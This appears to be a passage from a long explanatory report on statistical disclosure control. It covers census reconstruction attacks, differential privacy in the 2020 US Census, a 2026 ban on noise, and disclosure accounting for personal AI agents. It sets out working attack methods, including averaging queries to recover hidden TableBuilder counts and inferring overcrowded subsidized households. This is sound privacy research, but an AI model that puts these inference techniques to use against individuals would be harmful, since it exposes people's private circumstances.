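The attack correctly inferred the answers of at most 2.3 million people in the vulnerable group, fewer than one US resident in a hundred. The paper's summary gives the figure as 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy, but 3.4 million is the size of the whole group. The attack missed most of the others because the Bureau had moved or changed their records. Swapping therefore hid about a quarter of the people who most needed protection and did little for the rest.

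The attack exposed other people with less certainty. About 23.8 million people in blocks of fewer than 100 residents differed from their block's majority, and the attack was right about them more than half the time. Its accuracy was at least 32.6 percentage points higher than that of guessing in proportion to the block's makeup.

This answers Francis's objection for people who differ from their neighbours, since guessing the majority is always wrong for them. Jarmin and colleagues add that his 11% is probably too high, because swapping had made blocks look more uniform than they were and the census had filled in nearly six million missing people, often by copying details from a neighbour.

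Kenny and colleagues used surnames to help predict people's race and ethnicity. According to Jarmin and colleagues, Kenny's team combined census tables with names and addresses from North Carolina's 2021 voter register, and its predictions were about 90% accurate. Francis reports that adding noise to the tables did not make the predictions worse. Kenny and colleagues argued that good statistical prediction is just as revealing as reconstruction, and that harm should be measured by how much an attacker's beliefs change after a release.

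Jarmin and colleagues reply that some of the voters had lived elsewhere in 2010, so the North Carolina tables could not have disclosed their answers, and the predictions about them came from other people's data. They also reject the proposed measure, because a rule against changing beliefs would forbid useful research. For example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer changes what everyone believes about each smoker, including those who took no part in it.

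The leave-one-out test settles what counts as a breach of census confidentiality, but a resident who would prefer that nobody could guess her race gets no protection from it if her neighbours are like her. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* makes a related point about the Bureau's evidence. The share of records an attacker rebuilds measures how certain the attacker can be overall. Differential privacy, the standard behind the new system, does not limit that certainty. It limits how much difference one person's record can make, so the comparison with guessing is a better argument for differential privacy than the number of records rebuilt.

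The researchers published the programs that rebuild the records and calculate solution variability, so outsiders can check much of the experiment. But checking the inferences against real answers requires the confidential responses, and the Bureau allowed only the journal's editor and referees to do that.

### Finding households that break the rules

The Bureau's researchers say they chose inferring race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that many more people would mind if an attacker could infer that they were in a same-sex marriage or had more people living with them than their lease allowed.

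*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing* (Steed, Qing and Wu, 2024) tests the last of these. Residents of public housing have told researchers that they fear eviction if officials learn who lives with them, and some people leave children off their census forms. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which pays for much of this housing, suggests that landlords allow at least two people per bedroom, and the paper treats two as the limit. The department also publishes the number of flats of each size in most subsidized properties.

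Suppose a block consists of 12 subsidized flats, eight with one bedroom and four with two. The census tables show that six of the 12 households have three or more members. At most four of those six can live in the two-bedroom flats, so at least two must be in one-bedroom flats and over the occupancy limit, even though nobody has identified which households they are.

Real blocks are harder to analyze because subsidized and unsubsidized households live side by side. For each block, Steed and colleagues used a computer to look for an arrangement of households that fit both sets of statistics and kept every subsidized household within the limit. If none existed, at least one subsidized household had to be over the limit. They found this in 1,004 of the 10,224 blocks they examined, including 62 with fewer than 15 subsidized households.

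In most of the 10,224 blocks, the computer could find two reconstructions that disagreed about every household. Only 16 blocks had a single possible reconstruction in full detail. The conclusion about overcrowding still held in the 1,004 blocks because every reconstruction that fitted the figures contained an overcrowded household. Muralidhar's objection fails in such cases because an attacker can be sure of whatever all the possible reconstructions have in common, however many there are.

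The attacker can also try to reconstruct fewer details about each household. When Steed and colleagues kept only household size, number of bedrooms, whether the head was non-Hispanic white, and whether the household included a child, 344 blocks had a single solution. Those blocks contained 170 households that were over the limit and unlike any other on their block.

Steed and colleagues looked for blocks containing an overcrowded household and did not try to name anyone. They tested the attack on an artificial population in which 4,590 blocks contained such a household. Without any protection, the attack flagged 2,391 blocks, all correctly. After they swapped 10% of households, it flagged 1,532 blocks, and 98% were correct. When they added noise similar to that in the Bureau's new method, it flagged 6,703 blocks, but only 56% were correct, not much better than the 45% expected from choosing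 at random.

The real figures are less reliable than the artificial ones. The Bureau estimates that 3.7% of the renters it counted in 2010 were duplicates and that it missed 8.5% of renters. Some of the 1,004 blocks may therefore have had no overcrowded household, and the two government datasets may not always describe the same buildings. A landlord could probably detect overcrowding more easily by watching the entrance, but the attack needs no access to the building and can cover thousands of properties in a few hours.

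### One household, several counterparties

The same reasoning works on a personal agent's messages. Suppose the teacher has two children, and her sister, who has left a violent partner, is living with them in secret. The agent never mentions the sister. It truthfully tells the clinic that exactly two members of the household are under 16, the contents insurer that four people live in the flat, and the car insurer that nobody in the household is between 16 and 25. Anyone who combines these answers can work out that the fourth person is over 25, because two of the four are children and one is the teacher.

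Anyone who combines the three answers knows that another adult lives there. That adult could be a partner, a parent, a lodger or a sister of any age above 25, so many households fit the answers. As in the subsidized flats, they all share the fact the agent was supposed to protect. An agent that counted the possible households and found hundreds would wrongly conclude that the secret was safe.

A better check is to look for a household that fits every answer so far, including the one the agent is about to give, and has no second adult. If there is none, the new answer would reveal that the sister lives there. A computer can run this check almost instantly, because one family involves far fewer unknowns than a census block. When the check fails, the agent could give a vaguer answer, such as telling the contents insurer that three to five people live in the flat. The teacher and her two children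 would fit that range on their own, so the sister's presence would remain a guess. As with refusals, the agent should use that range for every household of that size, whether or not someone is hiding there.

The agent also needs its own version of the leave-one-out test, to distinguish what a counterparty could have guessed from what the agent gave away. Removing one person from a census leaves more than 300 million others, but removing the teacher from her agent's records leaves nothing. The agent can instead leave out a message and compare what the counterparty would believe with and without it. This is close to the measure that Kenny and colleagues wanted for the census. The objection about smoking and cancer has little force here, because the agent isn't publishing research about the population.

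Using the earlier figures for the teacher's age, an insurer would put her chance of being in her forties at 14.1% before any message, and at 30% once the agent had given her job and town. If the agent then says that she is in her forties, the chance rises to 100%. The two messages supply 2.8 bits about her age, 1.1 of them from the first message. An agent that counted only direct statements about age would miss those 1.1 bits.

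Sometimes an indirect message reveals nearly all of the private information. If the school district publishes its pay scale, an agent that tells the landlord the teacher's job and years of service has effectively told him her salary, even if it refuses every question about pay. Any landlord can read the pay scale, but without the agent's message he would not have known which line was hers.

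## Adding noise: the 2020 Census system, the 2026 ban and the case of a single user

The leave-one-out test checks figures an agency has already published. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, builds the same comparison into how figures are published. The agency randomly changes its figures before releasing them so that any result would be nearly as likely if any one person had never answered.

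### What the definition guarantees

Let M be the random procedure that turns records into published figures, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in that one of them includes one more person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 they are equal, and the published figures reveal nothing about anyone. At ε = 1, one can be at most 2.7 times the other, and at ε = 5, at most 148 times.

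Suppose the teacher is the only woman aged 40 to 44 on her block. The agency adds a random whole number to the true count of 1, and each number is e times less likely than the one a step closer to zero. The published count is right 46% of the time, one too high 17% of the time and one too low 17% of the time. So the published count will be 1 with probability 46% if she lives there, and 17% if no such woman does. The ratio of these probabilities is e, which makes ε = 1. A reader who thought both cases equally likely before seeing a 1 would then be 73% sure that she lives there. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 1,000 women.

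If the agency publishes a second table about the same people, with fresh noise, the ratios multiply and so the values of ε add up, a property called composition. One table at ε = 1 and another at ε = 0.5 give at most ε = 1.5 together, whatever else the attacker knows. The clinic and the hospital that each published a k-anonymous table had no such rule, and suppression doesn't have one either. Abowd and Hawes explain in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* that two sets of tables can each hide their small counts properly and still expose them in combination.

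An agency can therefore set a total, the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among its tables. Counts for different blocks can each use the same allocation in full, because each person lives on only one block. Calculations that use only the noisy figures add no privacy loss. Abowd and Hawes, who worked on the 2020 system at the Census Bureau, compare this accounting to the invention of double-entry bookkeeping. The accounting for the 2020 Census has to cover every release until the records open in 2092.

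### From the nation down to the block

The simplest way to use differential privacy in a census would be to add noise to each block and sum the blocks to get larger areas. The errors would only partly cancel. With a typical error of five people in each of the 5.9 million blocks, the national total would typically be off by about 12,000. State totals need to be accurate because they decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. In 2020, a margin of 26 people gave the last seat to Minnesota instead of New York, according to *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), a review of the new system that the Bureau requested from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

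The Bureau's solution, the TopDown algorithm, takes separate noisy counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. It then works down from the nation, looking at each level for the non-negative whole numbers that add up to the figures for the level above and are closest to the noisy counts. Some figures stay exact: the population of each state, and for each block the number of homes and the number and type of shared residences such as dormitories and prisons.

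An imaginary state has 1,000 people, 700 in one county and 300 in the other. The noisy county counts are 706 and 297, which add up to 1,003. To bring the total back to 1,000, the algorithm subtracts 1.5 from each and rounds the results to 704 and 296. The smaller county has three blocks with 290, 8 and 2 residents, and their noisy counts are 287, 11 and −3. The closest non-negative numbers that add up to 296 are 286, 10 and 0. The largest block's count is 1.4% below its true population, and the smallest block's count has dropped from 2 to 0.

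Correcting negative counts adds a systematic error to the random error from the noise. To produce the redistricting data, the algorithm counted people in 2,016 combinations of race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence on every block. That makes almost 12 billion counts for 331 million people, so at least 97% of the true counts are zero. Noise raises many of these zeros and lowers many others. The algorithm moves the negative ones back to zero but may leave some of the positive ones, and the extra people are taken from larger counts. Working from larger areas down to blocks reduces this error, because a combination with no members in a county can have none on its blocks.

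JASON reproduced the bias with a simplified version of the algorithm and traced it to the Bureau's requirement that the output consist of records for whole, imaginary people. The Bureau's existing software could make tables only from individual records, which can't represent negative counts. JASON found this requirement hard to justify to outsiders. The Bureau allocated more than a fifth of the privacy-loss budget for counting people to the 2,016 combinations, which it never published. JASON recommended releasing the noisy counts behind the published tables, including negative numbers, so that users could see the noise and correct for it.

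### How the budget grew

The Bureau published trial versions of the system so that users could object before the real data came out. The later versions use a variant of differential privacy that adds noise drawn from a bell curve and measures privacy loss with ρ (rho) instead of ε. The Bureau converted ρ into a limit on ε and allowed a one in ten billion probability, δ, that the loss would exceed this limit.

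| Date | Version | ε for the redistricting data | Largest ratio, e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Test in Providence, Rhode Island | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| October 2019 | First trial on 2010 data | 6.0 | 403 |
| May 2020 | Revised trial | 4.5 | 90 |
| April 2021 | Last trial | 12.2 | 199,000 |
| June 2021 | Final settings | 19.61 | 328 million |

The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the final budget. It gave particular weight to redistricting and to the Justice Department's need for accurate counts by race to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Data users' complaints about earlier trials had pushed the budget up, which reduced the errors. The average error in a county's total population fell from 76.5 people in the October 2019 trial to 1.3 with the final settings, partly because the algorithm had also improved.

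The figure of 19.61 is somewhat higher than it needs to be because it is the sum of two separate figures, 17.14 for the counts of people and 2.47 for the counts of homes. Converting the combined ρ of 2.63 in one step, using the standard formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives about 18.2.

Neither number gives a strong guarantee. JASON considered the strongest possible attacker, who tries to tell whether the records include a particular fact and accepts a 1% false alarm rate. At ε = 0.25, this attacker would detect the fact at most 1.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the final settings, the lowest limit JASON could derive was 99.7%, so high that it guarantees almost no protection. JASON noted that the true limit is lower but knew of no precise way to calculate it. A real attacker would probably do worse still, because the guarantee holds even against someone who knows everyone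 else's record. The Bureau also spread its privacy budget across many counts, so the noise in each was larger than the total suggests.

The Bureau therefore had to rely on trial attacks to show that the system protected people. In an early version of the attack using commercial data, the share of the population correctly identified fell from 17% to 8.2% at ε = 16. The attacker in that test did not try to correct for the noise. JASON concluded that the Bureau had not measured the danger in practical terms, and that it was unclear whether the new system was strong enough to remove it.

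### Who felt the errors

The noise had the largest effect in areas with few residents. Bureau statisticians measured how much it changed the largest racial or ethnic group's share of a block group's population, compared with the 2010 method. In block groups with 50 to 99 residents, the share stayed within five percentage points only 52% of the time. The figure was 79% for those with 200 to 249 residents and over 95% for those above 450, which make up more than 98.5% of all block groups. Swapping had already altered the 2010 tables used for comparison, so some of the difference may be the older method's error.

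Voting districts combine many block groups, so these results suggest that the data were good enough for drawing most districts. Kenny and colleagues were more critical of the April 2021 trial. They found that it undercounted precincts that were mixed by race or party, and that maps drawn from it would probably break the equal-population rule for districts. The Bureau then raised the budget again. In 2024, Kenny and colleagues found the TopDown algorithm and swapping about equally accurate. The errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors but could be substantial in places with few people.

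Those other errors are large. The Bureau estimates that the 2010 Census included 10 million people by mistake, mostly duplicates, and missed 16 million, some of whom it had made up for by filling in records. Its simulations of taking the same census again suggest that the count for a county with fewer than 1,000 people would change by 1.6% on average, or about 14 people in a county of 900. An average error of 1.3 people from noise is small by comparison. For single blocks and small minorities, however, the noise can be larger than the group itself.

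Native American reservations were a special problem because they cross the boundaries that the algorithm follows. The Navajo Nation, for instance, extends into Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, so its count would be the sum of many smaller counts and their errors. After tribal organisations protested, the Bureau gave tribal areas their own branch of the hierarchy. It allocated about 32% of the privacy budget for counting people to the total population of the tribal areas in each state that has them.

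### Swapping, and errors nobody could see

Users had worked with altered data for decades. The Bureau began swapping households in 1990, but swapping didn't affect the redistricting data until 2000. The Bureau was more likely to pick households that stood out from their neighbours, and it exchanged their records with those of households in a "nearby" area that matched them in number of people and number of adults. It kept secret how near the areas were and what errors swapping caused, because that information might have helped someone undo the swaps.

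Differential privacy works even when an attacker knows the whole method, including the range of likely errors, because the attacker still doesn't know the random numbers. So when the Bureau switched to it, errors that users had never been able to see became public. Desfontaines thinks this explains much of the anger among demographers and social scientists, who could no longer ignore that their data were noisy. The early trials were also much less accurate than the final data, which explains some of the remaining anger. Alabama sued to stop the system but later dropped the case, and states across the country drew their district maps with the noisy data.

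As a test of whether more swapping would have been enough, the Bureau applied a stronger form of it to the 2010 records and attacked the swapped data with a nearly perfect list of names, ages and addresses. The table gives the results that Abowd and Hawes report.

| | 2010 swapping | Stronger swapping | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the list whom the attack got right | 75.5% | 46.6% | 27.4% |
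| Matches that were right | 77.8% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Same, for people unique on their block by sex and age and unlike its majority | 81.4% | 33.4% | 24.0% |
| Reported error in counts of under-18s | 0 | 256 | 10 |

Stronger swapping protected people less than differential privacy and was about 26 times less accurate for children and 34 to 39 times less accurate for the two adult age groups. The 24% in the third row is close to the 20% an attacker achieved in blocks with only one possible reconstruction by guessing race and ethnicity in proportion to the block's makeup.

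Swapping would become much less accurate because the Bureau would have to move so many households. About 57% of the population were unique on their block by age, sex, race and ethnicity. In some states the Bureau already had trouble finding partners of the right size in 2010, and any more swapping would mean searching for them far away. The Bureau would also have to stop publishing exact totals for every block, because an attacker can use them to work out how many records to rebuild there.

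The designers of the winning method ran this comparison and chose the swapping rate and the privacy budget, and they acknowledge that both choices are debatable. The results don't rule out a better form of swapping, but they show that the Bureau had a practical reason for its choice of method. Critics who doubt that the reconstruction attack was a serious threat can accept these results and still object that the Bureau gave up too much accuracy to prevent it.

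### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise in any of their statistical products. Department Administrative Order 216-26 makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only if a law forbids coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The department adds that the order must not conflict with any law, so Title 13's duty of confidentiality remains in force.

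The order's definition of noise mentions only added random values, so it was unclear whether the ban covered swapping. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* confirmed that it covers record swapping and synthetic data. The ban therefore rules out both the method used from 1990 to 2010 and the one used in 2020. It doesn't apply to data already published, or to studies by outside researchers who use confidential records in the Bureau's secure facilities.

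The Bureau says that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its statistics, and that the order puts accuracy first. Supporters of the older methods regard them as more transparent and easier to understand, according to *What's the noise?*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute. This argument has some merit, since anyone can see what "between 40 and 49" means and a blank cell can't be mistaken for a number. A Commerce Department spokesperson also told NPR, the public broadcaster, that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in its data. She did not reply when asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The order contains no evidence about accuracy.

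Dwork and the scientists who signed her article see a political motive. They cite a paper from the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which objects that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from a census that asked about it. The scientists reply that the law already forbids publishing such facts about a person. They also say the department bypassed legally required procedures. The think tank's paper shows that some opponents of noise wanted more information about individuals, but it doesn't show that the department issued the order for that reason.

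Critics of the ban most often object to the loss of detail. Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely, and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Beth Jarosz, vice-president of the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), objected that neither the public nor outside experts had been consulted. She added that the Bureau might be unable to publish data on counties with only a few hundred residents. The Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)* cites an NPR correspondent's report that the Bureau had removed several web pages mentioning differential privacy or noise infusion. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) reports that even critics of the 2020 system have expressed deep concern about the order.

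### Is a rounded figure more accurate?

APDU also disputes that the order will make the data more accurate, since rounding can introduce larger errors than noise does. Suppose a hundred blocks each have four Asian residents. If the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest ten, it publishes a hundred zeros, and a mapmaker who combines the blocks into a district gets 0 instead of 400. If it adds noise at ε = 1, each count is off by about one on average, and the errors largely cancel, so the total will typically be within 14 of 400. (In practice the noise would be larger, because the Bureau has to divide its budget among many tables.)

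The Bureau could avoid the rounding error by publishing one rounded total for the whole district, but it doesn't know where the district will be. If it published rounded totals for many overlapping areas instead, readers could start to work out the small counts, as they did for the four beer businesses.

Rounding is better when a reader needs only one figure and has to know how wrong it could be. A count rounded to 40 guarantees that the true number is between 35 and 45, whereas a noisy count of 40 gives only a range of likely values.

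### What the ban has done so far

The order's first major effect was on the American Community Survey. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was looking for a way to publish them that complied with the order. It hoped to publish them later in the year. In September the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order. On 16 September Jarosz (2026) told a users' forum in *ACS Data Delay* that there was still no firm date. The Bureau expects the survey to finish changing to the new methods by 2029.

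Detail about small places is most at risk. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and APDU warns that even county figures for such places may be difficult to publish. Schools that plan by single year of age may get only five- or ten-year bands. Researchers can apply to use the confidential records in secure facilities, but few rural communities have one nearby or the staff to use it. Losing local detail could also affect the teacher's agent, which needs local tables to estimate how many people share her job and age.

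Most of the Bureau's main economic indicators already rely on suppression, so the order barely affects them. For the 2030 Census, the Bureau plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and ask users for comments. A new presidential administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but the Bureau has to prepare as though it will stand.

Opponents of noise have been less successful in court. College Republicans at the University of South Florida and others challenged the 2020 Census over its use of differential privacy and its estimates of people in shared residences. Their first complaint failed in February 2026 because they had sued too late, and their second failed in July because they lacked standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The Supreme Court's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) docket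 lists their appeal for the justices' conference of 13 November.

### Noise for a population of one

No department has forbidden the teacher's agent to add noise, so it could in principle use the method the Bureau can no longer use. But noise works by hiding one person among many, and her agent represents only one person.

Removing the teacher from a census changes each count by at most one, so noise of about one or two people is enough to hide her. Her salary is harder to hide because the figure depends on her alone. If the agent gives a landlord a noisy version of it, and salaries can range from $0 to $200,000, the definition requires any given answer to be nearly as likely whichever salary in that range is hers. The noise therefore has to be large enough to cover the whole range. With the standard method, the average error is $200,000 divided by ε. At ε = 1 the error is $200,000, which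 makes the landlord's number meaningless. At ε = 5 it is still $40,000, on a salary of $60,000.

Technology companies such as Apple and Google have added noise to each user's data before collecting it, a method called local differential privacy. It suits them because they want to know about millions of users together, and over that many the errors cancel out. Abowd and Hawes note that this method is less accurate than adding noise after counting, even for a census.

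The difficulty is clearest with yes-or-no questions. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a method for surveys on embarrassing subjects that makes each person's answer partly random. In the version used here, the respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then e^ε times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, which is the largest ratio that differential privacy allows.

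The landlord asks whether the teacher has ever been evicted. Five percent of tenants have been evicted. If the landlord knows that her agent uses randomized response, the landlord can draw the following conclusions.

| ε | Chance that the answer is true | Chance she was evicted, after "yes" | Chance she was evicted, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 51.4% | 0.3% |
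| 5 | 99.3% | 88.7% | 0.04% |

At ε = 1, seven out of eight people who answer "yes" have never been evicted, so a landlord who rejects them all is mostly turning away good tenants. At ε = 5, he can nearly take the answer as true, so the noise barely protects the applicant. At values in between, the answer is too unreliable for him to use but still too revealing for the applicant to give safely.

For a survey, ε = 1 would be good enough. Suppose 10,000 tenants answer and 2,921 say yes. The researcher would expect 2,689 to say yes if nobody had been evicted, and 7,311 if everybody had. The result is 5% of the way from the first number to the second, so about 5% of the tenants have been evicted, give or take one percentage point. The researcher learns the rate without learning which tenants were evicted, but the rate is no use to a landlord choosing one tenant.

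Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If the landlord asks five times and the agent randomizes afresh each time at ε = 1, the privacy losses can add up to ε = 5. He could then take the majority answer and be right 88% of the time. The agent can prevent this by randomizing once and repeating the same answer, but it then has to remember what it told him. Other questions related to the same fact still add to the total loss.

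### Answers that are false on purpose

Even with a well-chosen ε, the teacher's agent would sometimes give a false answer. At ε = 1, it would tell the landlord 27% of the time that she has never been evicted. If she gets a lease because of that answer and the landlord finds out, he may accuse her of misrepresentation, and explaining that her software chose the answer at random would not help her much.

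Tenants with clean records would fare no better, because the same agent would tell 27% of their landlords that they had been evicted. Each false statement could make an applicant lose the flat.

The agent could avoid deceiving anyone by adding that its answer has a 27% chance of being false, but the landlord would then probably turn to another applicant. If the agent instead says that the teacher is in her forties, or that she earns between $55,000 and $65,000, the landlord gets less detail than he might like, but he can rely on the answer and she can safely sign it.

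## Keeping account of what many counterparties have been told

A landlord who hears that the teacher is in her forties may be the fifth party this month to learn something about her. Checking each message separately would miss what the answers reveal together. The three answers that showed her sister was in the flat were each harmless alone. To catch such combinations, the agent needs to keep a record of what it has disclosed and check it before answering.

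| Date | Recipient | Attribute | Answer given | Might share data with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Letting platform | Age | 40 to 49 | Its insurance company |
| 2 March | Letting platform | Work | Education | Its insurance company |
| 9 March | Insurance company | Household | 3 to 5 people | Letting platform |
| 20 March | Clinic | Age | Date of birth | Hospital, pharmacy |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. If the agent assumes that nobody shares data, it will overlook the platform that owns an insurer. If it assumes that everybody does, it will see no point in giving anyone an age band, because the clinic has her date of birth. It has to guess which groups might plausibly share data, such as companies with the same owner or parties that hold the same phone number for her. Ten counterparties can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so it can't treat them all as equally likely.

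### Agencies that answer custom questions

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they let outsiders design their own tables. TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), lets people choose census attributes such as age, sex and suburb, and returns the counts automatically, without a statistician looking at the table first.

According to *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019), the software protects respondents by accepting only certain kinds of question, hiding low counts, and adding a small random number, within fixed limits, to the other counts. It adds the same number whenever the same people make up a count, so nobody can cancel out the noise by repeating a question and averaging the answers.

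TableBuilder applies this rule with what *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (2023) calls a cell key method. Each person's record has a permanent random key. The software combines the keys of everyone in a count and uses the result to look up the noise in a fixed table, so two differently worded questions that pick out the same people get the same answer. The ABS has published descriptions of the method, but Cameron (2023) notes in *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* that they don't contain enough detail to reproduce the noise exactly.

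The UK's Office for National Statistics uses cell keys in its tool for building tables from the 2021 Census of England and Wales. It also swapped some households' records beforehand, and the tool withholds results for areas where a table would be too sparse.

### How averaging defeats the same-answer rule

Asghar and Kaafar found a way around the rule. Suppose an analyst wants the exact population of a suburb and the noise is a whole number from −2 to 2. The analyst asks how many residents are under 40 and how many are 40 or over, and adds the answers. The analyst then does the same with people in their twenties and sixties and with everyone else. Both pairs cover the whole population, but each group is a different set of people, so each answer has its own noise. Twelve age bands can be split into two groups in 2,047 ways, so the analyst can collect 2,047 separately noised totals for the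 same population.

If all five noise values are equally likely, the noise in one answer has a variance of 2, and the noise in the sum of two answers has a variance of 4. Averaging 200 such sums reduces the variance to 0.02, so the typical error is about 0.14. The average then rounds to the right whole number more than 99.9% of the time.

The analyst can also uncover a count that the software hides. If the attack reveals 4,210 residents aged 20 to 79, and 4,211 when those over 95 are included, the suburb has one resident over 95.

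Asghar and Kaafar tested this on an artificial dataset, with the ABS algorithm set to add noise of up to 2 and hide counts of 4 or less. With about 400 queries for each of 107 categories, they recovered every count, including the six hidden ones. On an extract of 32,561 records from the 1994 US Census, with noise of up to 5, they recovered 93% of the counts by age with 500 queries for each age. They did not attack the real Australian census, for ethical reasons.

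When Asghar and Kaafar reported the weakness, the ABS told them that it would cap each user's queries, give guests only highly aggregated data and monitor the usage logs. They welcomed tighter access but doubted that caps and monitoring would be enough, because nobody knows how many queries are safe and a researcher studying men and women in different occupations might send much the same queries as an attacker. They recommended increasing the noise roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so that four times as many questions would need twice the noise.

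The British tool is probably harder to attack this way, because its users have to choose from ready-made categories and can't group ages as they like. That leaves far fewer ways to split the same people.

### Storing coarse answers and reusing them

Averaging repeated answers reveals nothing more when each answer is true and comes from a fixed hierarchy. A landlord who hears "40 to 49" a hundred times learns nothing after the first. But a language model that writes a new answer each time may tell one counterparty that the teacher is in her early forties and another that she is in her mid-forties. Together these suggest 43 or 44, as overlapping ranges did earlier. The agent should choose a coarse answer once, store it, and send the same words to everyone allowed that level of detail.

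The stored answer, like the noise in TableBuilder, should depend on the fact and not on the wording of the question. The agent should also use the teacher's age band when asked when she graduated, how long she has until she retires or whether she qualifies for an over-45s discount. TableBuilder can compare the records behind two questions, but an agent has to use judgement to recognise that a question about graduation is also about age.

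A stored answer goes out of date when the fact changes. If the agent reports an income of $50,000 to $60,000 in March and $60,000 to $70,000 in April, anyone with both answers knows that the user's income passed $60,000 in between. The agent can make the timing less exact by updating such answers on a fixed date each year, much as Apple does with age ranges, which is one reason for the account to record dates. When a counterparty needs a more precise answer, the agent should record the finer level and assume that everyone who might share data with that counterparty has it too.

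### Filters and odometers

The Census Bureau could divide its ε among tables it had chosen in advance. In 2016, Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan studied the harder case, in which an analyst sees the earlier answers before deciding what to ask next and how much of the budget to use on it. They proposed two tools for this case.

A privacy filter enforces a limit on privacy loss set at the start. If the limit is ε = 3 and earlier answers have used 2.5, the filter allows another answer that uses 0.5 and refuses one that uses 1. A privacy odometer has no limit but gives an upper bound on the loss so far, which must hold whenever the analyst decides to stop.

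Simple addition works for both filters and odometers, but it overstates the loss from many small answers, because their effects partly cancel. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 add up to 10, while a tighter formula gives about 6.3, with a one in a million chance that the loss is higher. That formula assumes that the number of answers was fixed beforehand. An analyst who can stop at any time could stop just when the answers were unusually revealing. Rogers and colleagues proved that a filter can still come close to the tighter formula, while an odometer has to be somewhat looser.

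Filters only work if every answer has a finite ε, so they can't account for exact coarse answers from the teacher's agent, even though they seem to suit counterparties that choose their questions as they go. The agent says "40 to 49" with certainty if the teacher is 43 and never says it if she is 39. The ratio between those probabilities is infinite, so one such answer would exceed any limit. The agent can still count bits or list the remaining possibilities, but it has no theorem to guarantee that its count covers everything a counterparty could infer.

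Noise would not solve the whole problem, because one fact about a person usually appears in several places. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, that a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to as much as kε for a fact that appears in k records. If the teacher's diagnosis is in an email, a calendar entry, a pharmacy receipt and the agent's notes, ε = 1 for each record becomes ε = 4 for the diagnosis. They also show that different parties may see different traces of one fact. When an agent books around a medical restriction, the cloud host may see it look up the restriction, while the booking service sees only the chosen time. Lin and colleagues list continual accounting as a research priority.

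### Disclosure budgets in agent systems

Some recent systems keep a simpler account, in which their designers decide how much each disclosure counts. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits what a cloud-based model can learn about a user's files while it plans work for an agent. A program on the user's computer replaces each file with a short description that omits its name and contents, such as "document, requirements specification, recent, restricted".

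Revealing a file's type adds 0.5 points to the file's total, revealing its role adds 2, and revealing each tag describing its contents adds 1. Each link to another file adds 3. The program reveals a new detail only if the file's total stays within its limit. Repeating a detail that the planner has already seen adds no points.

The researchers tested how well these details identify a file when no limit applies. An attacker trying to pick the right file out of 15 succeeded 33.5% of the time when given its type, 78.6% when given its type and role, and 94.1% when given the full description. The test shows why a limit is useful, but it doesn't show how much the default limit protects.

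In another test, the agent worked through 58 tasks in one session. By the end it had used up the budgets in all ten kinds of work, and it excluded eight files entirely. Average plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. But quality fell from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks, which used the same files repeatedly, while it rose on security incidents and documents.

PlanTwin protects files and has only one recipient, so a personal agent would need to adapt it. The agent would have to keep a separate total for each group of counterparties that might share data with each other. The amount each disclosure adds to the total would also have to vary by context, because "special-education teacher" reveals much more in a town of 9,000 than in Chicago. Yu and colleagues describe the amounts PlanTwin assigns as a practical rule, not a full mathematical guarantee.

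*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) scores what a user reveals over a whole conversation with a cloud-based model. Each type of detail has a weight, such as 0.9 for a date of birth, 0.6 for a salary, 0.5 for a location and 0.3 for an employer. The score is the sum of the weights multiplied by 1 + 0.3(n − 1), where n is the number of types revealed so far. If the teacher mentions her town, the score is 0.5. Adding her employer raises it to 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and adding her salary raises it to 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24.

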